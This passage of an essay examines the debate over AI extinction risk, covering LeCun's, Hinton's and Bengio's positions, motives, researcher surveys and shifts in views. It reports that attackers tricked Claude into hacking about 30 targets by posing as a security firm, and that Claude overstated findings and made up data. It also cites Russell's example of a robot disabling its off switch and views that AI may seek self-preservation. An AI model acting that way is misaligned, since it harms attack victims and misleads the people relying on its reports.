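A warning can be stronger evidence of danger when the speaker takes a risk by giving it. For example, an employee who could lose his job over a warning might speak out with a probability of 30 per cent if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not. If an observer had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, the employee's warning would raise it to 40 per cent.

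A warning is informative only if the speaker would have said something different had the facts been different. A lifelong pessimist who would warn about any new technology is honest, but listeners learn as little from his warning as from the executive's.

A speaker's motives affect how far a claim should be trusted only when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. Most of the arguments about extinction could be checked without trusting anyone. Russell's argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee gains by disabling its off switch can be assessed without knowing who employs him, as can LeCun's claim that designers can add guardrails. When Hinton said that AI might take over within 20 years, however, he was partly asking people to trust his judgement, so it was fair to ask what might have influenced it.

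In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch dated October 31, 2024, Andrew Ng listed rewards for spreading fear in five bullet points. A start-up could impress investors, since a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot", and a consultant could sell help with complying with new laws. He then wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about the effects of a policy.

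Ng's later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), undercuts part of his list. It described a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to alarm people about AI. It reported that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better. If so, extinction was a poor choice for anyone who only wanted to frighten the public, though it might still have impressed investors or ministers.

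### LeCun's interests and Ng's

Meta also stood to gain from LeCun's position. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones. Developers would build on Meta's standard, and Meta could sell services around it. Rules against open release would have ruined that plan. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* described LeCun's dismissal in its headline as the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game".

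Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called extinction fears preposterous, and some critics explained his opinion by his salary. If he would have said this whether or not the fears were justified, his statement is not evidence for or against them. The critics' explanation also doesn't easily account for Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who made their living from AI too but said the risk was serious.

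LeCun may also have influenced Meta more than Meta influenced him. He wrote in the Hugging Face file that interest in the first Llama model and in his lab's earlier open software had convinced Meta's leaders to release Llama 2 openly. The Decoder suggested that he might have started the whole strategy, and noted that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer. If someone joins or shapes a company because he believes in openness, his resulting stake in openness is not the cause of that belief.

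Ng also had a financial interest in AI, since he sold AI courses and ran AI Fund, which invests in new AI companies. In his 2023 Halloween letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he reported that talk of extinction was putting high-school students off AI. The students were taking courses designed by a company that AI Fund had invested in. His account may be accurate, but the fear he complained about was bad for his own business, and he accused other people of having financial incentives in the same letter.

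Hinton and LeCun both later left their employers. If their salaries explained their views, those views should have weakened when the salaries stopped, though this is only a rough check.

Hinton continued to treat extinction as a possibility after he left Google. He had called it "not inconceivable" while still at the company, and he later put the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, as Fortune reported. At 77 he told Zhao that he saw warning people as his mission. A wish to please Google cannot explain this, although he did gain attention, one of the rewards on Ng's list.

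LeCun still dismissed extinction risk and defended open release after he left Meta, so his salary there does not explain these views well either. But he had since gained a large financial reason to say that LLMs were a dead end, though he had already been saying so for years. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*, reported that he had raised $1 billion for a company built on the belief that Meta had chosen the wrong technology. In May 2026 he advised the public not to listen to chief executives on job losses, because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026). He had a competing interest himself, because his investors were betting that those products were weaker than they looked.

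### Personal remarks

Some accusations were about personality and politics more than money. In the autumn of 2023, a social media user posted a list headed "The psychology of AI alarmists". It gave Elon Musk a "savior complex", called Hinton an ultra-leftist and an eccentric, described Bengio as a "hopelessly naive idealist", and belittled Russell's career. LeCun replied with a mock confession, "I giggled", which got about 1,000 likes.

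In the same period, he posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends. It got about 9,000 likes. The list had mocked both Hinton and Bengio without giving any reason to think either was mistaken, since a naive idealist can be right about a danger.

TIME reported that LeCun had likened the fear of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult". He was harsher about Amodei, who warned about AI while building it. According to The Decoder, LeCun wrote on Threads that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a huge superiority complex. LeCun left out the reason Amodei's company, Anthropic, gives for building AI, which is that other companies will build powerful AI anyway and it is better to have a cautious one among the leaders. Many people doubt that reasoning, but someone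 can hold it without being corrupt or thinking that the public is stupid.

LeCun also faced such accusations. In May 2024 he told Musk that he was a scientist, not a business person. Musk replied that LeCun was "just following orders", a phrase notorious as the excuse of Nazi defendants after the Second World War. Musk then asked what research LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun said he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk told him he was going soft, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By then Musk had his own AI company, which competed with LeCun's employer.

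### Anthropic's hacking report in November 2025

LeCun made the charge of regulatory capture again two years later, after Anthropic announced in mid-November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 targets, including banks, technology companies and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic said the attackers had tricked Claude by telling it that it was working for a security company running defensive tests, and that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

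Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator, responded on X that "this is going to destroy us - sooner than we think" unless the country made AI regulation a priority at once (quoted in Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*). LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that open models would be "regulated out of existence" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). He had used the same phrase against Tegmark in 2023.

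The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. Motive was more relevant here than in the argument about off switches, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude had done. Anthropic had caught the attackers because it ran the model itself, so the report also made a closed model look good.

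The best reason for doubt, however, was a gap in the report. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not published a single indicator of compromise, meaning a trace, such as an internet address or a file, by which other organisations could recognise the same attacker. That criticism would have been fair even if the publisher had nothing to sell. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made up data. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power would have had good reason to leave that out.

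Murphy's conclusion went well beyond the evidence, since an attack on 30 organisations does not show that AI will destroy anyone. But LeCun's reply did not show that the attack was invented. A year later, British officials reported a rise in AI-assisted hacking, some of it using open models. That rise suggests that Anthropic's general warning was sound, but it does not confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent or show what the company hoped to gain.

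Warnings about hacking did not always help the company that gave them. In June 2026 the Trump administration acted against Anthropic to try to avert a hacking crisis. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security specialists feared the precedent would discourage American companies from building tools to find and fix flaws. The outcome does not clear Anthropic of LeCun's charge, since a company can try to capture its regulators and fail, but it shows that frightening a government is a risky way to gain an advantage.

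Hassabis, whose sincerity LeCun had vouched for, made the proposal that best fits LeCun's worry about who writes the rules. In July 2026 he called for an AI standards body and said that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded largely by fees from the firms it oversees. If the leading laboratories paid for a similar body and helped write its standards, they could set terms for their open competitors, even if Hassabis's fear of the technology was sincere.

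## What AI researchers believed and how they reacted

Both sides also appealed to other experts' opinions. In autumn 2023, LeCun wrote on X that the "*vast* majority of AI scientists and engineers", himself included, shared his view of the debate, and he called on this silent majority to speak up. In another post he said almost everyone thought that making superhuman AI safe was "eminently doable". In November, Hinton complained that LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of many equally qualified experts.

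LeCun and Hinton could both have been right. Hinton's complaint required only that a substantial number of qualified people disagreed with LeCun, even if they were a minority.

### When to defer to experts

AI researchers have had no feedback on whether their views about extinction risk are right. Engineers find out whether their bridges stand up, which is why people who can't check a bridge's design can rely on them. Many AI researchers have also read the same few essays and posts, so they may hold far fewer independent opinions than there are researchers. A researcher who has spent a career on image recognition knows a lot about training networks but may never have studied how a capable system could escape control.

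Disagreement among experts makes it even harder to defer to them. A reader of Marcus's newsletter guessed that 1,000 physicists polled in 1950 would all have called nuclear weapons an existential threat, while ten leading figures in AI would give at least four different answers. The reader thought this made it hard to blame Congress for regulating too much or too little.

A small example shows why counting heads does not settle the matter. Suppose 90 per cent of experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent put it at 10 per cent:

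average = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

median (the middle answer) = 0.1%

The average is about eleven times the majority's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the minority. In this example LeCun would be right about the vast majority, and Hinton would still have a case that the risk was not tiny. Neither the average nor the median is clearly the correct way to combine the answers. A few wild guesses can dominate the average, while the median would not change if the worried minority had said 90 per cent.

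LeCun did not have to adopt a view halfway between his own and Hinton's. An expert who has found the mistake in a colleague's argument can reasonably set aside that colleague's conclusion, but an expert can also be confident without having found a mistake. The same applies to Hinton when he sets aside LeCun's opinion. People who cannot judge the arguments themselves have more reason to care how many experts are on each side.

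### The survey of October 2023

A large survey of AI researchers was under way while LeCun and Bengio were arguing on Facebook. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. They sent the first invitations on 11 October 2023 and closed the survey on 24 October, five days before Tegmark and LeCun clashed over lobbying. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

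Everyone was asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The shares in the last column come from the journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

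| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause either within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes either | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

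These results support Hinton's complaint. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, so LeCun was disagreeing with far more than a handful of colleagues.

The survey results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim about a vast majority, at least if he meant that researchers dismissed the danger. On the question that all respondents answered, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad result at least a 5 per cent chance. But 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. LeCun could also have cited the roughly 55 per cent who said that concern about future AI risks was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

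The survey also tested LeCun's claim that almost everyone thought safety was eminently doable. Respondents read a summary of Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which is closer to LeCun's view that the worry was premature.

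### How far the wording and the missing answers matter

When the survey results came out in January 2024, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the finding. The headlines were misleading, because a median of 5 per cent means only that half the answers were at or below that figure and half at or above it. The questions also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the results don't show how many respondents thought humans would die out.

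The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent when the question specified loss of control of AI, but 5 per cent when it covered AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the researchers had assigned them at random, so mentioning loss of control probably made people think of a vivid danger and raise their estimates.

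Other wordings can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but one who thinks a disaster is unlikely yet possible may still write 5 per cent with no particular reason to prefer it to 0.5 per cent.

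A smaller 2022 study, described by Grace and colleagues, covered only extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent, and people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments gave 0.38 per cent.

The other weakness is the 85 per cent who did not answer. Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI. One of them objected that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey at all. Without any assumption about the missing people, the possible range is enormous. If 47 per cent of those who answered gave at least 10 per cent, the share among everyone invited could be:

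lowest: 0.15 × 47% ≈ 7%

highest: 0.15 × 47% + 85% ≈ 92%

A more realistic test is to suppose that researchers who gave at least 10 per cent were twice as likely to respond as the rest. If p is their true share, then:

2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p) = 0.47, so p ≈ 31%

Even with a bias that strong, nearly a third of researchers would still give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The bias would have to be considerably stronger for LeCun's claim about the vast majority of researchers to be true.

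Some evidence suggests that the bias was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues also compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. The shortage of industry researchers matters because LeCun had spoken of engineers as well as scientists. But the median answer about extinction was 5 per cent in both industry and universities.

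### Later surveys

A survey with a very different question appears to support LeCun's view. In June and July 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse and 8.8 per cent misinformation. One respondent said they were worried not about a Skynet-like machine going rogue, but about how people would use much stupider AI for their own benefit.

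O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. They also criticise Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for forcing them to express uncertainty as a probability.

Yet the two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Only 3.4 per cent of researchers put extinction first, but the rest did not necessarily reject the risk. The categories were also narrow. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment had separate entries, and adding them to existential risk gives a total of up to 12 per cent.

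This survey also had a problem with missing answers. Invitations went by email to 99,516 people, and the reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so company engineers were again a minority.

The survey does support LeCun's claim that the silent majority favoured open-source platforms, since most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. However, it did not define "advanced AI models", so some respondents may have been thinking of small research models and others of the most powerful systems. Another survey, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, lends some support to his argument that LLMs were a dead end. Of the 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial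 Intelligence surveyed, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for the split. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. LeCun and Yudkowsky had disagreed along much the same lines.

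Both men could find support in Field's figures. 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can think Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want colleagues to take the danger seriously, but the posts on X rarely expressed that view.

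Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the arguments. When he asked about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's explanation also doesn't fit LeCun, who had discussed the coffee robot with Russell in 2019.

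In the most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. These figures are less useful for this dispute than they appear, because the examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A bad enough series of cyberattacks could cause $100 billion in losses without threatening anyone's life, so someone who agreed with LeCun about extinction could have given the same answers.

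Together, the surveys support a weaker version of LeCun's claim. Most AI researchers thought extinction unlikely and worried more about other things, but a large minority put the risk higher than most people would accept when crossing a bridge or flying.

### Researchers outside the main group

Individual reactions are harder to assess because many survive only in the Hugging Face file of LeCun's posts, and he naturally recommended people he agreed with.

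Julian Togelius, a colleague of LeCun's at New York University (NYU), wrote an essay against regulating AI at the technical level instead of by its uses. He called such regulation "a terrible, terrible idea and a threat to our digital freedoms". LeCun praised the essay and also recommended comments by Kyunghyun Cho, another NYU colleague, on President Biden's executive order. Cho thought the order had "a number of weird definitions and weirdly specific points" but was worth reading for what it showed about the White House's priorities.

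Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, supported LeCun on the limits of LLMs, describing them as powerful aids to thinking but no substitute for human intelligence. He was more careful about risk and legislation, saying his position was "not exactly identical to anything any of the key players have already publicized" and listing some points on which he agreed with others. LeCun replied that he agreed with every point.

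These posts are about regulation and the abilities of LLMs, not whether AI could kill everyone. A researcher could agree with LeCun on both subjects and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, so the posts are weak evidence for the majority he claimed.

A user called alex_peys came closest to speaking for that majority. He wrote that many people in the field, himself included, were "too busy working on this stuff" to argue on Twitter, and that LeCun was completely right, as he had been about neural networks. LeCun thanked him. Being busy plausibly explains why a majority might stay silent, but researchers who were worried might have been too busy to argue as well. Only a survey can reach both groups, and even surveys miss many busy researchers.

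Melanie Mitchell had taken LeCun's side at the Munk Debate in June. That November, Marcus split his support between LeCun and Tegmark. He began his verdict on the affair with "There were no winners here", but went on to name Tegmark as one. He said Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind had joined in "rather soberly". One of Marcus's readers asked who needed AI to doom humanity "when we have jokers like this lot pulling the strings".

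### Readers of the safety forums

Most people on AI safety forums thought LeCun had lost, and many discussed his motives before his arguments. After his exchange with Yudkowsky in April 2023, several readers quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will struggle to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. One called LeCun a troll. Another guessed that he was making little effort because he thought he had higher status than his opponents, and that he would think harder if a ban on large models gained political support. A third replied that more effort would probably just help him find cleverer reasons for the same conclusion.

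Some readers looked for the strongest version of LeCun's view. One wrote that he seemed to be saying that the problem looked manageable and that people could reconsider if things began to look bleak, not that there was no threat. This reader explained the dispute better than either man had on X, describing it as a disagreement about how much warning people would get and whether companies such as Meta would stop if they failed to make their systems safe.

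Readers also criticized Yudkowsky's side. One doubted that LeCun would ever answer a wall of text, and thought people worried about AI should explain their case more and stop acting as if they had already dealt with every simple objection. Another found Yudkowsky's argument more convincing but disputed his chess example.

In early May 2023, just after Hinton left Google, a forum writer made a dubious claim of their own about expert opinion. The writer accused LeCun of misrepresenting the field and argued that the "dominant perspective among experts" was that AI might well be extremely dangerous, because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories were all concerned. But five famous people are no better evidence of what the field believed than the unnamed majority LeCun had cited. In the survey that October, researchers were divided, but most thought good outcomes more likely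 than bad ones.

LeCun's manner on Twitter irritated one reader who replied to that post. But this reader had first learned about AI from people who feared it, wondered whether the resulting picture was biased, and asked where to find the clearest statement of LeCun's thinking.

### What the likes on LeCun's posts measure

Likes might look like a quick way to find LeCun's silent majority. The file of his posts records these totals from the autumn of 2023:

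- a photograph with Hinton and Bengio, about friends who disagree: 9,000
- a prediction that open-source models would soon be unbeatable: 3,400
- the call for the silent majority to speak up: 2,100
- a defence of jazz: 1,400
- "I giggled", about the list mocking Hinton, Bengio and others: 1,000
- a link to his long defence of open research, written in answer to Tegmark: 742

By these numbers, what he wrote about his friendship with Hinton and Bengio was twelve times as popular as his argument against Tegmark, and what he wrote about jazz was almost twice as popular as that argument. These numbers don't show that researchers cared more about jazz than about open research.

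The number of likes on a post depends partly on how many people saw it, and the file has no view counts. If 900,000 people saw the photograph and 20,000 saw the link to his answer, 1 per cent liked the photograph and 3.7 per cent liked the link, so the post with far fewer likes would have had the more approving audience. The file also doesn't identify who liked the posts, and most users of X are not AI researchers. LeCun's followers were more likely than others to see his posts, and X does not publicly count people who read a post and disagreed.

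People could also have liked LeCun's call to speak up for different reasons, because he had put three views into one sentence. They may have rejected extinction scenarios, supported open-source software, or believed people could make AI safe.

Even if each of the 2,100 likes had come from a different AI researcher, they would not show that a majority supported him. O'Donovan and colleagues found about 165,000 people who had written AI papers over roughly four years, and 2,100 is 1.3 per cent of that total.

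### Whether the exchanges changed researchers' minds

No published study appears to have examined whether the arguments on X and Facebook changed what AI researchers believed. Such a study would need to survey the same researchers before and after an exchange, and compare those who had read it with those who had not.

The closest evidence on what researchers believed comes from two rounds of a survey by Grace and colleagues, in summer 2022 and October 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Munk Debate all came between the two rounds. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent both times, and the mean rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. On a broader question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per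 cent.

Over the same period, researchers did bring forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and its successors seem to have changed their minds about the speed of progress, while their estimates of the danger stayed about the same after a year of public argument. But the two rounds surveyed different people, and only 149 answered the extinction question in 2022. The second round also ended before the fiercest exchanges began. Grace's organisation ran another round in 2024, and the results were due soon, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A yearly survey still could not separate the effect of the posts from that of newer models.

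Two small experiments suggest that short arguments do little to change the minds of people familiar with AI. Field had each respondent read a brief passage chosen at random: Russell's warning, a dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

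*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience taken before and after an hour-long event in March 2026. Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, spoke about the danger and then answered objections. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Ten people are far too few to establish a pattern, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the posts of 2023 worked similarly, they would have had more effect on newcomers who read them than on the researchers LeCun and Hinton were arguing about.

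## Did the participants change their positions?

The participants kept posting and giving interviews for years, so their views in 2023 can be compared with their views in late 2026. Their readers left a less complete record of their own opinions.

A common worry is that arguing in public entrenches people, making them less responsive to evidence against the positions they have defended. A researcher who has called a danger ridiculous in front of a huge audience will look foolish if he later takes it seriously, and so will one who has predicted extinction if he later decides it is unlikely.

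### How to recognise entrenchment

Someone who holds the same opinion after three years of argument is not necessarily entrenched. Several other things look much the same from outside:

- Persistence means keeping a view because the evidence still seems to favour it.
- Polarisation is growth in the distance or hostility between two groups.
- A harsher tone can go with an unchanged view, if someone simply becomes ruder about what he always believed.

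Polarisation can happen even when everybody weighs the evidence properly. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both then hear of an incident that they agree is ten times as likely if the danger is real. Their new estimates should be:

sceptic: (0.001 × 10) ÷ (0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 1%

worried researcher: (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%

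The gap between them has grown from about 10 to about 52 percentage points, although neither made a mistake. On X, the sceptic would still call extinction very unlikely and the other would now call it more likely than not, so readers might well conclude that both had refused to change their positions.

Entrenchment would show up in the factor of ten, the weight a person gives the evidence. If the sceptic had agreed beforehand that such an incident would count for a lot, then dismissed it when it happened, he would be protecting his conclusion. So would the worried researcher if he had said that years of safe operation would reassure him and then ignored them. Testing for entrenchment therefore requires a standard the person stated in advance and evidence that meets it. To blame the public argument, one would also have to know that the person would have changed his mind if he had kept his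 opinion private.

### Hinton and Bengio changed their minds first

Hinton and Bengio changed their positions substantially, but before their main exchanges with LeCun. Hinton told *The New York Times* in the spring of 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. LLMs had turned out to reason better than he expected, and he was impressed that one of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to see that digital networks can share knowledge faster than brains can. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different material and then pool what they learn by sharing the changes to their weights, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences.

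Bengio mostly changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He had already taken Russell's coffee robot argument seriously in 2019, when he pressed LeCun to answer it. But he had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, until ChatGPT's command of language persuaded him that it might be much closer. He has said that he also thought about the future his children and grandson would have. That may explain why he stopped putting the subject off, though it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

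Both men had signed the extinction statement by 30 May 2023, five months before LeCun accused them of helping companies that wanted to ban open research. The autumn exchanges therefore cannot explain why they became worried, but could have made them less willing to reconsider.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Hinton's figures show why a probability of disaster means little without a time period. On 9 September 2026 the BBC asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) gives the estimate as more than 10 per cent within the next decade. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton replied that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable and that it would be silly to say 1 per cent, though nobody knew how to calculate a proper figure.

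Hinton's estimate of the yearly danger roughly doubled, assuming the risk is the same every year, although his headline figure stayed at 10 per cent. He had earlier offered 10 per cent as a reasonable number to give governments for the next 20 years, which is only about 5 per cent over 10 years. His later figure was 10 per cent over 10 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes the earlier remark.

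Hinton's estimates did not rise steadily, though. Bensinger and colleagues also quote him as saying in April 2024 that the risk was "more than 50%". He has explained that the higher figure is his own impression and that he usually gives a lower one because other researchers see less danger, which suggests that he is not entrenched.

Bengio's statements became more urgent. In November 2023 he thought existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) quoted him as saying he completely agreed with LeCun that human-level AI might take "a few years to a few decades". In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported.

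The main dated statements on probability, timing and policy are these:

| Participant | Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | June 2023 | Probability: the idea of a grave threat is "preposterously ridiculous" | Taylor |
| | November 2023 | Timing: human-level AI in a few years to a few decades, by Bengio's account | Business Insider |
| | February 2026 | Timing: superintelligence possibly not in his lifetime | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
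| | October 2026 | Probability: not worried "at all" about extinction | Forlini |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Timing: digital intelligence overtakes people in 5 to 20 years | His post on X |
| | April 2024 | Probability: "more than 50%" | Bensinger and colleagues |
| | September 2026 | Probability: 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable. Policy: stronger global regulation | 凤凰网 |
| Bengio | November 2023 | Timing: the same range as LeCun. Policy: governments should listen to independent voices as well as companies | Business Insider |
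| | By May 2026 | Timing: a risk of extinction within 10 years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| | September 2026 | Policy: treaties, and guardrails like nuclear arms controls | The Korea Times |
| Ng | October 2023 | Probability: large companies are "creating fear" of extinction | *The Australian Financial Review* |
| | 2024 | Policy: regulate how people use AI, not the technology | *The Batch* |
| Tegmark | March 2023 | Policy: a pause of at least six months | Future of Life Institute |
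| | Autumn 2025 | Policy: a ban on developing superintelligence | Future of Life Institute |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Policy: an indefinite worldwide halt | *Time* |
| | August 2025 | Probability: extinction is "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with current methods. Timing: possibly within a year or two | Bensinger and colleagues |

Positions changed most on timing. In 2023 LeCun and Bengio gave the same range, and Hinton's fell inside it. Hinton later told the BBC that he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. That would put it before the end of 2036, whereas his post of May 2023 allowed until 2043. LeCun's remarks moved towards a later date, but his 2026 answer was about superintelligence and his earlier range was about human-level AI, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Hinton and LeCun polarised in the sense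 that their estimates moved further apart. Hinton could cite the rapid improvement of LLMs as evidence for his change, and LeCun could cite the continued absence of household robots.

### LeCun on obscurantism, extinction and Amodei

LeCun's opinion of the danger hardly changed. In November 2023 he wrote on X that the idea that knowledge is too dangerous for people to access "has a name: Obscurantism". In June 2026 he applied the phrase "medieval obscurantism" to anyone who blocks an AI because they believe it is dangerous (Alcolea, 2026, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*).

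On 22 November 2026, LeCun directed this criticism at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Someone had posted a video of Amodei warning Congress that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. LeCun replied that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun called this a new form of medieval obscurantism and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

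The video was more than three years old. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) dates the testimony to 25 July 2023 and reports that LeCun then called Amodei's circle a messianic cult that wanted to save humanity from itself.

LeCun could cite a real false alarm. OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice president of research, at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The next day, *New Scientist* called the fear exaggerated. When researchers at Cornell University later scored how believable the model's output was, a smaller version that OpenAI had already released got 6.72 out of 10 and the full version got 6.91. Someone who has seen a warning fail like that has a decent reason to discount the next one from the same source and keep their position. But GPT-2 could only write text, so its harmlessness is little evidence that agents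 that can break into companies' computers are harmless too.

In an interview with Fortune published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said that he was not worried "at all" about extinction and that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets. Both remarks, which Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, fit what he had been saying since 2023. The interview is easy to misread because Fortune's headline applied "zero concerns" to human extinction.

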